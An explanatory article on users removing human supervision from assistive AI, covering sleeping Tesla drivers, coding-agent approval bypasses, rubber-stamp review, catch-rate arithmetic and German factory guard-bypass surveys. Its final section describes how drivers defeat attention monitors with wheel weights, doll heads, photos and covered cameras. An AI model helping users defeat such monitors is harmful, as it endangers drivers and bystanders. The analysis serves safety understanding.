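# Users who remove human supervision from assistive AI

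## Assistive AI and the human supervisor its safety depends on

Many AI systems that steer cars, write software or draft medical and legal documents depend on a person to watch them and correct their mistakes. Users sometimes remove this supervision on purpose. One Tesla owner told NBC News that he sleeps while the car's Full Self-Driving software is running. "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away," he said. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, quotes him from an NBC investigation that found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel.

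This owner said he stopped watching the car because it had improved. He can't stop any of its mistakes while he sleeps, so whether he is safer than he was with the older software depends on how often the car makes a dangerous mistake and how often he would have stopped it if he had been watching.

### What the terms mean

An *assistive system* is an AI system designed to work while a person watches it and can correct it. The *supervisor* is the person expected to do this. In a car, the supervisor is whoever sits behind the wheel. For a coding agent, a program that writes, edits and runs software on a user's behalf, it is usually the programmer who set the task. For a tool that drafts clinical notes, it is the doctor who signs them. The supervisor is often also the customer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user of an AI agent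 has to pursue a goal with it while judging the safety of each step it takes.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an assistive system, that argument assumes that a person is supervising. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) ask companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to account for the failures they expect and how well human supervisors cope with those failures. They suggest that a similar analysis could suit highly capable production cars, which their owners supervise. If nobody is watching, the safety case no longer supports any conclusion about whether the car is safe or dangerous.

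The *intended use* is the use that the developer states and has assessed the system for. The owner's manual entry for Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* specifies "a fully attentive driver", so sleeping at the wheel falls outside the intended use. *Foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended use that a developer could reasonably expect from ordinary human behaviour. The US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi applied the phrase to Tesla's sleeping drivers in a letter to the transportation secretary, quoted in his office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026). Calling misuse foreseeable does not settle who is to blame, and the law has its own tests for that.

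Driving has the best-known vocabulary for how much supervision a system needs. SAE International, an engineering standards body, numbers the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times because the car isn't required to give a warning before it makes a mistake. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within the conditions it was designed for, and a Level 5 car would need none anywhere. The level is based on the maker's intention and indicates little about the car's skill, so on a good day a Level 2 car can seem identical to a higher-level one from the driver's seat. The safety engineer Phil Koopman explains in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that a car that crosses a continent without a single intervention is still a Level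 2 car if its manufacturer designed it to have a supervisor.

### Four ways to remove the supervisor

Some assistive systems check that the supervisor is present and paying attention. A car may track the driver's eyes or sense hands on the wheel. A user can bypass such a check with a defeat device, an object or piece of software that makes the system detect an attentive supervisor when the supervisor is absent or inattentive. The user has to know that the check exists and prepare a way around it, so this is hard to do by accident.

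Users don't need to deceive the system to remove supervision when the developer provides a setting for it. Coding agents commonly show an approval prompt, a request that the user allow an action before it runs, but some have a bypass mode that turns these prompts off. Because the developer built this mode and the user chose it, neither can easily claim to be surprised by the result.

The check can also stay in place without anyone performing it, as when a programmer approves a command unread or a doctor signs a draft after glancing at the first line. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI, one of whom said that even a long session could be mindless when the user's replies were mostly "yes", "no" or a demand to fix something. The problem is older than AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*,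 writes that a classic way to make control-room operators watch a steady process was to have them keep a log, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Neither a log nor a record of approvals shows whether the person was paying attention.

Supervision can also be lost when a system is moved to a job that has no supervisor. For example, a hospital might buy a tool that drafts replies to patients for a doctor to check, then a year later set it to send the replies directly to patients. Nobody has fooled a monitor or skipped a review, because the new job includes neither. The people who made the change may never have read the developer's assumptions about the original job.

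A developer who wants to respond has to know which of these is going on. A better camera does nothing about an unread signature.

### Deliberate removal and lapses of attention

In a lapse, the supervisor means to watch but fails, whereas in deliberate removal they know that the design requires watching and arrange not to do it. The difference is clear in extreme cases. A driver whose mind wanders after two hours on a motorway has lapsed, while one who fits a defeat device before setting off has deliberately removed supervision.

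The interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues include cases that fall in between. One participant knew that the checking had stopped and called it "more of a discipline problem". Another might not notice, when really busy, that it had stopped. A third examined the system's work at first, found it good, and then decided to let it carry on alone. That decision was modest and fairly reasonable, and it is difficult to say at which later task it turned into neglect.

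People can also believe they are supervising when their supervision has no effect. In the experiment that followed the interviews, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a silent defect, an error that the visible checks did not expose. Participants handed over work with such a defect still in it in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. None of these participants had removed any supervision. Monitors have a related limitation, since a camera can detect where the eyes point but little else. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, objects to rules that rely on drivers being visually engaged, arguing that eye tracking cannot detect whether a driver's mind is elsewhere.

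Koopman describes people who apparently buy advanced driver assistance planning to let it take them home when they are drunk. Some of them may sincerely think this is the safer option. They stay in the driver's seat with their eyes open, but they have planned in advance to be unable to supervise the system.

One workable way to distinguish removing supervision from a lapse is whether someone planned it in advance or knowingly continued it. Fitting a device, changing a setting or telling staff to approve everything counts as removal. A reviewer who notices that he no longer reads what he signs, and keeps signing, has also removed supervision, even though it began as a lapse. The distinction matters for blame and remedies, but it doesn't affect the damage, which depends only on whether someone would have stopped the error.

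### How much safety a supervisor adds

The relation between the system and its supervisor fits in one line:

harm rate = dangerous error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The dangerous error rate is how often the system makes an error that would do harm if nobody intervened. The catch rate is the share of those errors that the supervisor stops before they do harm, so the share that gets through is 1 − catch rate. Removing the supervisor reduces the catch rate to zero, so every dangerous error does harm and the harm rate rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − original catch rate).

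In a hypothetical example, a system makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, and its supervisor catches 99% of these errors. The system then causes harm once per 100,000 hours. Without the supervisor, it would cause harm once per 1,000 hours, or 100 times as often. If the supervisor caught only 20% of the errors, the system would cause harm once per 1,250 hours, and removing the supervisor would make harm only 25% more frequent.

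| Dangerous errors (invented) | Catch rate | Harm with supervisor | Harm without supervisor | Increase on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 99% | 1 per 100,000 hours | 1 per 1,000 hours | 100 times |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 20% | 1 per 1,250 hours | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1.25 times |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 85% | 1 per 67,000 hours (about) | 1 per 10,000 hours | 6.7 times (about) |

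Even short absences by a good supervisor can greatly increase harm. If the supervisor with the 99% catch rate sleeps through one hour in every hundred, and dangerous errors are as likely in that hour as in any other, that hour contributes about as much harm as the other 99 together. The overall harm rate roughly doubles. If the supervisor sleeps through ten hours in every hundred, the rate is almost eleven times what it would be with constant supervision.

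Catch rates measured in reviewing tasks are closer to 20% than to 99%. Participants in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. At those rates, removing the reviewer would multiply the harm by 1.3 to 1.7. But researchers planted the errors in both studies, and in the coding study they designed them to get past the visible checks. A driver whose car is heading for a barrier has a much clearer signal. Where the catch rate is as low as in these studies, a user who skips the review gives up rather little safety, because the safety case was already weak.

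### Why a better system can be less safe

The last row of the table describes an improved system that makes dangerous errors a tenth as often, but the catch rate has fallen from 99% to 85%. Harm therefore occurs about once in 67,000 hours instead of once in 100,000, or 1.5 times as often. The improvement would have reduced harm only if the catch rate had stayed above 90%.

The size of that fall is made up, but there are good reasons to expect one. Koopman gives the hypothetical example of a car that stops at only half of all stop signs. Its driver will be ready to brake at every one. But if a car has stopped at 999 stop signs in a row, hardly any driver will be ready to brake when it runs the thousandth.

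In a paper mainly about process plants, Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of why this happens. She observed that designers automate because they consider human operators unreliable and inefficient, but still leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operators have to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation erodes their ability to do either.

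Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. She also wrote that operators will not monitor a machine effectively once it has run acceptably for a long period. Manual skill decays too. A practised operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but one who has only been monitoring may overcorrect and set it swinging, and will have trouble telling whether the original fault or the attempted fix is causing the swings. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who must take over suddenly has had no such preparation. Drivers face the same problem with less time to respond. Koopman notes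 that a drive can go from normal to fatal within seconds, while a person who has tuned out can need tens of seconds to work out what is happening.

To catch an error, a supervisor has to notice it, understand it in time and respond correctly. Small failure rates at each step add up. A supervisor who manages each step 95 times in 100 catches about 86% of errors, which is roughly the final rate in the invented example.

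Bainbridge's most serious objection would apply even to a supervisor who never tired. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than the operator can, and then asks the operator to confirm that the decisions are right. The operator can judge only whether they look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training one. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, which produce plans, actions and text faster than a user can meaningfully review them. Their position paper gathers other people's findings, so it broadens Bainbridge's case more than it adds new measurements.

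Some newer experiments bear on whether rarity itself lowers the catch rate. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed data from students who sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When one picture in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, although the experimenters had told them the proportion beforehand. The miss rate fell as cancerous cells became more common. Under a majority vote of seven reviewers, the miss rate appeared to rise, because each reviewer was already more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to spot it. The 51.1% figure does not carry over to cars, because a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours is far rarer than one picture in ten and may also be far more conspicuous than an odd-looking cell.

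In the coding study, participants' alertness may have faded quickly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and over the whole study participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

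Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, make an economic version of the argument. Checking takes effort, and almost all of that effort goes into work that was correct anyway. According to Wharton's summary of their research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as the AI's errors become rarer, and a rational manager may even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps the staff engaged.

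The paradox arises only when the supervisor was good to begin with. In the invented case with the 20% catch rate, making errors ten times rarer can only help. Even if the supervisor then gave up altogether, harm would occur once in 10,000 hours instead of once in 1,250. A system can also improve so much that the supervisor no longer matters. For the original system to run alone as safely as it did under a supervisor who caught 99% of errors, its errors would have to become a hundred times rarer. Improvement is risky when the system is reliable enough that people stop watching it but still makes too many errors to run unsupervised.

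### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives a scraped bumper and a death the same weight. A supervisor who catches most minor errors but few serious ones will have a high catch rate and a poor safety record. Calculating the harm rate separately for each kind of error fixes this, but it requires far more data.

Errors also differ in how easily people notice them. Participants in the coding study readily noticed the visible failures, while the share of silent defects they resolved ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Bainbridge described automatic controls that compensate for a developing fault and so hide it until it can no longer be controlled. Some errors, such as a sudden swerve, can't be stopped by any supervisor, however attentive. Koopman classes these as design defects.

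This unevenness can lower a catch rate even when users are as careful as before. Suppose a coding agent makes 100 dangerous errors, of which 90 are visible and 10 silent, and its user catches 99% of the visible ones and 39% of the silent ones. The overall catch rate is 93%, and about seven errors get through, six of them silent. If the developer then eliminates every visible error, dangerous errors become ten times rarer, but the catch rate drops to 39% and about six errors still get through. A developer who announced the tenfold improvement would be telling the truth but could mislead people about how many fewer errors get through.

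Finally, the formula leaves out the harm that supervisors cause by intervening, which would need its own term. Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator, for example, makes a plant oscillate while trying to steady it, and a driver may grab the wheel from a car that was about to do the right thing.

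## Why users remove the supervision

People usually have reasons for removing a safety check, and many stem from the check itself or from what the people around them do. Researchers have studied this longest in factories, where workers bypass the guards on machines. A guard is a barrier, such as a fence or a door, that keeps people away from moving parts. Many guard doors have an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when the door opens.

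The comparison with AI is imperfect because a machine guard protects even an inattentive worker, whereas a human supervisor has to notice a problem and act. But a guard, like an approval prompt or a driver monitor, gets in the way of someone who wants to finish a job, and that person can often disable it.

### Bypassed guards in German factories

Germany's statutory accident insurers sponsored two surveys of the problem, which Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) reported in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*. In the first, 940 people completed a short questionnaire. According to the full report from the insurers' umbrella body, now called DGUV, about 65% were inspectors or workplace safety specialists, and the rest were other company staff and managers on training courses. On average, respondents estimated that workers had bypassed about 37% of the guards on metalworking machines.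 Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, divide this into 14% bypassed permanently and 23% temporarily.

The 37% is an average of people's estimates, not a count of guards. In-house safety specialists gave a lower estimate, just under a third. A later guide, DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011), nevertheless presents the 37% as proven.

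For the second survey, inspectors filled in a detailed questionnaire whenever they found a bypassed machine on a routine visit or an employee pointed one out, which produced 202 cases. The sample probably overrepresents bypasses that were easy to see, and it has no comparison group of machines with intact guards. But bypassing wasn't confined to old equipment, since 58% of the machines dated from 1995 or later.

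In the first survey, faster work, pressure to perform and higher output made up 43% of the answers to an open question about why people bypass guards. Convenience was also a common answer; *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, 2011) reports 238 mentions of it. Ignorance or underestimation of the danger came up less often. In the second survey, the inspectors could ask the operators themselves, and about a quarter named faster work and higher productivity as the benefit. Others wanted to see what the tool was doing, which the guard prevented.

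Bypassing a guard was also easy. It took about 12 minutes on average and required no special tool or key in three quarters of the cases. It usually didn't get anyone into trouble either, as companies tolerated it in almost 60% of the cases and expected it of their operators in about 14%. Apfeld also reports strong pressure from colleagues in 10%. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's own service staff had shown the customer how to bypass the guard, which gave workers some reason to think it was allowed.

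Operators considered the bypass less dangerous than inspectors and safety specialists did. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), operators rated the hazard at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. The researchers think operators come to believe that nothing will ever happen because they work at the bypassed machine every day without incident. This explanation assumes, not unreasonably, that the inspectors' rating is roughly correct. There had been 27 accidents and 13 near misses on the 202 machines, but the bypass wasn't necessarily the only cause.

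DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a follow-up survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, conducted from 2020 to 2022. Respondents estimated that workers bypass guards on 27.2% of machines across all industries and on 39.6% in wood and metal companies. These figures count machines, while the 2006 figure counts guards, so we can't tell from them whether bypassing has become rarer. More than half of the respondents believed it had.

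The newer survey supports the idea that people bypass safeguards that get in their way. About 45% of respondents reported that workers frequently or permanently bypass movable guards such as interlocked doors. Only 15% reported the same for light barriers and similar devices, which hinder the work less. Respondents most often associated bypassing with troubleshooting, followed by setup and repair. All three tasks require a close view of moving parts.

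Managers' attitudes seem to matter too. Where they tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Accidents caused by bypassing had occurred in 36.8% of the tolerant companies and 17.9% of the others. But each company had a single respondent, and someone who notices that managers tolerate bypassing is probably also more likely to notice bypassed guards and remember accidents.

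### Scoring the incentive to bypass

If people bypass guards because of what they gain, a designer should be able to predict which guards people will be tempted to bypass. DGUV's research institute developed a scoring method on this principle. According to *MaSeM*, DGUV's page for a web version of the method, it has since become part of ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards.

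For each guard, the assessor lists every task that people do behind it, including rare ones such as cleaning. The assessor then asks whether the operating mode in use is permitted for each task, and whether anyone can do the task with the guard working. If either answer is no, the incentive is "high". Otherwise, a person who knows the machine imagines it without the guard and rates each possible benefit, such as faster work or a better view, as 0 for none, + for slight or ++ for clear. A single + makes the incentive "present". If all the ratings are 0, the incentive is "low".

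The guard's overall score is its worst score on any task. DGUV forbids averaging the scores because people often leave a bypass in place after the task that prompted it. A problem with a job done once a month can therefore leave the machine unguarded all month.

One example is the movable guard on a lathe, a machine that spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. The last row below is a case from a Canadian paper mill, and the other two rows are invented to complete the example.

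| Task behind the guard | Possible with the guard working? | Benefit of bypassing | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting a part | Yes | 0 | Low |
| Clearing metal chips | Yes | + (faster) | Present |
| Adjusting the tool | No | Not rated | High |

The guard scores "high", although it causes no trouble during the lathe's main job. Under DGUV's rules, that score makes the lathe an unsafe machine that its manufacturer has to improve. Disciplining the operator would leave the cause in place. A score of "present" is less conclusive. It means there is a temptation to bypass the guard, but whether anyone does also depends on the company's culture and on how much the guard bothers the workers.

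The real case comes from Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah (2020), in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*. They extended the method to 72 possible incentives, including habit, stress and missing supervision, and had five safety practitioners apply it to 37 activities on 18 machines in four Quebec plants. Workers were bypassing guards in 20 of the 37 activities. For the lathe, the practitioner recorded that the guard blocked the view of the job and access to it, that bypassing made the work easier, and that the guard had to come off for adjustments. The tool rated the task "significant", the second highest of its four levels.

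The practitioners' answers about the tool were 82% favourable, but that is weak evidence that it can predict bypassing. The tool's top two levels apply only if someone has already bypassed the guard, so a high score partly reflects what the assessor already knew. DGUV's method avoids this circularity because assessors can apply it to a machine that nobody has used yet.

The same questions apply to AI systems. Suppose a programmer wants a coding agent to work through the night. If the agent stops for approval every few minutes, the task is impossible with the prompts on, so the programmer has a strong incentive to turn them off. A developer who offers no safe way to run the agent overnight should expect users to run it unsafely. The owner of a Level 2 car who wants to sleep on the way home has just as strong an incentive to avoid supervision, but the manufacturer can't solve the problem by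 adding a sleep mode, because the car isn't safe enough to drive unsupervised. The score measures only the strength of the incentive, so someone still has to decide whether to make the task safe or prevent it.

### Why drivers stop watching

The most detailed accounts from drivers come from *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff et al., 2023), which reports interviews with 103 users of these Tesla systems. Autopilot was meant mainly for motorways. FSD Beta, the forerunner of today's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also drove on city streets and made more obvious mistakes there.

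The interviewers asked how people placed their hands, eyes and feet while the system was driving, whether they stayed attentive at all times and whether their habits had changed. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), which draws on the same interviews, lists the questions. Participants described becoming more relaxed as they gained experience with Autopilot. Some let their minds wander, some used defeat devices to drive with their hands off the wheel, and some had fallen asleep. With FSD Beta, by contrast, they said that having to be ready for a mistake at any moment was stressful and tiring.

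The same people therefore watched the worse system more closely, which fits the argument that reliability reduces supervision. The interviews can't show how common any of this is, because the participants were volunteers with a strong interest in the technology, and drivers who are asked whether they always watch the road know they are supposed to say yes.

The best-known figures come from a 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli questioned about 600 regular users, roughly 200 for each of three partial automation systems that required the driver to supervise. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

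People who are comfortable with something may not actually do it, and those who want a car that drives itself may choose Super Cruise or Autopilot for that reason. Even so, the gap between 53% and 12% is hard to explain by laziness alone. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving on mapped roads, and General Motors advertised it that way, while ProPILOT Assist at the time generally required hands on the wheel. The survey and interviews are several years old, and owners now use much more capable software, so they probably have more reason to relax than drivers did in 2022.

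A product's name can suggest what is allowed before the buyer has used it. In an earlier IIHS survey, published in 2019, Teoh asked roughly 2,000 drivers what they thought was safe to do with five systems, identified by name but not by maker. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. Courts and regulators have since considered such names as evidence, but the names can influence users whether or not they break the law.

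People also take similar cues from other users. The Tesla owner who spoke of a fading taboo was describing a social change as well as a technical one, and other owners can watch videos like those NBC found. People who post videos of naps at the wheel have usually arrived safely. Programmers who use coding agents also tend to approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. In each case, people rely on their own or others' experience of nothing going wrong.

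### What a clean record can prove

Suppose an owner has driven 20,000 miles without the car making a dangerous error. This feels like strong evidence that the car is safe, and its strength is easy to calculate.

If a system makes a dangerous error with probability *p* on each mile, and the miles are independent of each other, the chance of *n* clean miles in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this is very close to e^(−*pn*). The highest error rate still compatible with the record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one at which so long a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

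e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 20,000 clean miles, the upper bound is 3 in 20,000, or about one dangerous error per 6,700 miles, so the owner's record can't rule out a car that bad. Many people drive 6,700 miles in six months, so an owner who slept through every trip in such a car could expect about two dangerous errors a year.

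Users are also influenced by whose experience they hear about. Suppose 1,000 owners each drive 20,000 miles in cars that make one dangerous error every 20,000 miles on average. About 370 of them will see no error at all. They can truthfully say that their car has never made a dangerous error, and they are the owners most likely to recommend sleeping while it drives.

The rule assumes that the owner would have noticed every dangerous error. Someone who counts only accidents has much weaker evidence, because a supervised car's accident record reflects the driver as well as the software. The system in the earlier example makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, and its supervisor catches 99% of these errors. That supervisor has a 99% chance of getting through the first 1,000 hours without an accident. If the same person sleeps through the next 1,000 hours, the chance falls to 37%.

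The record also applies only to the conditions that produced it. A software update may raise or lower the error rate, and 20,000 miles of commuting on one motorway are weak evidence of how the system will perform on a snowy mountain road.

No individual could ever collect enough evidence about fatal accidents. The US rate was about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. By the rule of three, a car would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, which is 12,500 times the owner's 20,000 miles. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) with the slightly lower death rate of the time. They got 275 million miles, which they calculated would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and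 night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

Even this test is lenient, because the national rate includes drunk drivers, motorcyclists and old cars without modern safety equipment. A sober owner of a new car should want to beat it by a wide margin. A manufacturer with a large fleet can gather hundreds of millions of miles fairly quickly, but if drivers were supervising, those miles, too, measure the car's safety with a driver watching.

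### When skipping a check is reasonable

Users are sometimes right to drop a check. In the German study, over 9% of operators said that the bypass was necessary for their work. On roughly 30% to 40% of the machines where workers had bypassed a guard for automatic operation or for setting up, there was no safe way to do the job without the bypass. Those workers had judged the guard correctly, because the designer had overlooked part of their job.

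Some checks also take more time than they are worth. Suppose a programmer gets 200 approval prompts a day and spends five seconds on each, that one requested action in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the programmer catches 40% of the dangerous ones. These numbers are invented, but they aren't extreme. The programmer then catches one dangerous action per 25,000 prompts, or about one every 125 working days, after nearly 35 hours of reading prompts. The check is a waste of time if the agent is working on a disposable copy of the code and the worst outcome is an hour of repairs, but it is well worth the time if the agent could delete a company's customer records.

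The programmer has to deal with the prompts every day but sees them help about twice a year, which makes it easy to misjudge the second case. Misjudging it is even easier when someone else would be harmed. A machine operator who bypasses a guard mostly risks their own hand, while a driver who falls asleep also endangers people who never agreed to the risk.

A good reason for removing a check is usually a fact about the task. The programmer whose agent works on a disposable copy can explain why even a bad error would do little damage, and that holds however often the agent makes mistakes. "It has never gone wrong for me" is a much weaker reason, because it depends on a record that is nearly always too short.

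A user who has good reason to remove supervision for one task may leave it off afterward. The programmer who turns off the prompts for a disposable copy may still have them off the next week, when the agent is working on the live system. In the German factories, workers who had bypassed a guard for a particular task left it bypassed for automatic operation in 69% of cases.

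## Driver assistance: how attention monitoring works and how drivers defeat it

Most cars with Level 2 driver assistance monitor the driver and warn them when they seem inattentive. No sensor can measure attention directly, so these systems measure things that usually accompany it, such as a hand on the wheel or eyes on the road.

### What the sensors measure

The cheapest way to monitor attention is with a torque sensor, which measures how hard someone is turning the steering wheel. Cars with electric power steering already have one. A hand resting on the wheel usually pulls on it slightly, and the software treats this pull as a sign that a driver is present.

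A touch-sensitive wheel has electrodes in its rim that respond to a hand, much as a phone screen responds to a finger. The driver only has to touch the wheel, not pull on it.

A cabin camera films the driver's face, often in infrared so that it also works at night. Software finds the head and eyes and estimates which way they are pointing. The American Automobile Association's *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022) calls this direct monitoring and classifies systems that rely only on the steering wheel as indirect.

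Every sensor gets some drivers wrong in both directions:

| Sensor | What it measures | Attentive driver it may flag | Inattentive driver it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque sensor | Turning force on the wheel | One with a light, even grip on a straight road | One who reads messages with a hand on the wheel |
| Touch-sensitive wheel | Contact with the rim | One who wears thick gloves | One who dozes with a hand on the wheel |
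| Cabin camera | Direction of the head and eyes | One who wears dark sunglasses | One who faces the road but is thinking about something else |

The camera comes closest to measuring supervision, because a driver has to see a hazard before reacting to it. But it may not detect what the driver is looking at. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) studied Ford's camera system after two fatal crashes in 2024 and reported that it did not distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at an object in the same direction, such as a phone (*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026).

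### How a signal becomes a warning

The software first uses sensor readings to estimate whether the driver is paying attention. With a torque sensor, it compares the pull on the wheel with a minimum. With a camera, it assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the road, a mirror or the central screen. If the gaze leaves the road for too long, the car gives a warning. If the driver doesn't respond, the warnings become more insistent, and some cars eventually slow down and stop.

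The NTSB found that a brief glance at the road was enough to reset the warning timer in Ford's system. Suppose a monitor gives a warning after five seconds of looking away, and a driver repeatedly looks at a screen for four seconds and then at the road for one. The driver watches the road only a fifth of the time but never gets a warning, because each glance at the road resets the timer. A monitor that added up the time spent looking away over half a minute would count 24 seconds. The NTSB concluded that monitors need to evaluate patterns of glances over a longer period.

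A stricter monitor catches more inattentive drivers but also bothers more attentive ones. For example, a monitor that checks the driver every ten seconds makes 1,000 checks in just under three hours. Suppose the driver is inattentive at 20 of those checks. If the monitor detects 90% of the inattentive moments and wrongly flags 5% of the attentive ones, it gives 18 justified warnings and 49 false ones, or about one false warning every three and a half minutes. The false warnings give the driver an incentive to bypass the monitor, much as factory workers have an incentive to bypass a machine guard that interrupts their work.

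The manufacturer also has to decide what the car should do when the software finds no eyes in the picture. The driver may be wearing sunglasses, something may be covering the lens, or the seat may be empty. The cautious response is to give a warning or refuse to drive, which annoys people who wear sunglasses. According to Tesla's manual, quoted in *Tesla driver caught asleep at 100 km/h* (Lambert, 2026), camera monitoring "will not be activated" in several such conditions, including when sunglasses or a hat cover the eyes. The car then has to rely on the steering wheel to detect a driver.

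Correctly judging a driver's state helps only if the car responds sensibly. WIRED reported that Tesla had begun showing some drivers the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD" (Full Self-Driving). In a letter published by his office, Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi objected that this appears to encourage people to use the system just when they may be less able to supervise it. Driver assistance might still help someone who would otherwise keep driving drowsy without it, but the safer advice is to stop and rest.

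### Why drivers can fool every monitor

Attentive drivers usually keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and inattentive drivers often don't, so these behaviors are useful signs of attention. They become unreliable when a driver tries to fool the monitor, because an object on the wheel can pass for a hand and an object near the camera can pass for a face.

Drivers can also cover the camera lens, but this works only if the car keeps driving when the camera can't see anyone. A manufacturer can solve this by preventing the system from running without a clear view of the driver, though this can inconvenience people in sunglasses. Imitating an attentive driver is harder to prevent because the software receives the signal it expects, with no obvious sign that anything is wrong.

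Attention is harder to fake when the system requires several signs of it at once, especially if they have to match. Electrek's *Tesla’s self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads* (2026) recommends checking that the face belongs to a living person and that the head fits the position of the body. These checks would probably defeat many cheap devices.

### From steering-wheel weights to doll heads

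The first defeat devices for Teslas were steering wheel weights that imitated the pull of a hand. One product, the Autopilot Buddy, was sold as a "nag reduction device". In June 2018, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sent the seller a cease-and-desist letter. NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018) explains that the agency regulates such accessories as motor vehicle equipment. The agency gave the company until 29 June to certify that it had stopped marketing, selling and distributing the device in the United States.

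The action targeted only one seller, but others could easily copy the product, and Electrek reports that imitations stayed on the market. In December 2022, police in Bamberg, Germany, reported following a Tesla whose driver appeared to be asleep and finding a steering-wheel weight in the car.

The 2020 Model 3 that AAA tested had a cabin camera but didn't use it to monitor the driver. Tesla later began using the camera this way, and by 2024, according to Lambert, it had become the main monitor for Full Self-Driving. A weight on the wheel was no longer enough while the camera could see the driver, so people who wanted to avoid supervision tried to defeat the camera. Some drivers told NBC News that they had evaded it by wearing sunglasses or blocking its view.

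In June 2026, Electrek reported that sellers on Chinese shopping sites were offering small doll heads for $20 to $50. The heads were officially decorations but were meant to make the camera detect an attentive face. Some sellers offered screens showing blinking eyes. One Model 3 owner reportedly drove for 30 minutes with a doll head and got no warning, but a single drive is poor evidence of how reliably such a device works, particularly on other cars or later software. Popa also mentions owners who put photographs of themselves in front of the lens.

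Cameras have changed how drivers cheat and may have reduced how many do. A driver who would have bought a steering wheel weight might not bother with a doll head to fool the camera, or might be embarrassed to have one in the car. Nobody has published counts that would show whether fewer drivers now cheat.

### What videos and citations show

Of the 43 videos that NBC News found, 17 dated from 2026. The investigation also found 13 citations that police had issued to drivers in California. Krishnamoorthi's letter and the Reuters report *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026) both describe all 43 videos as appearing to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, but Popa describes the people as asleep or otherwise distracted.

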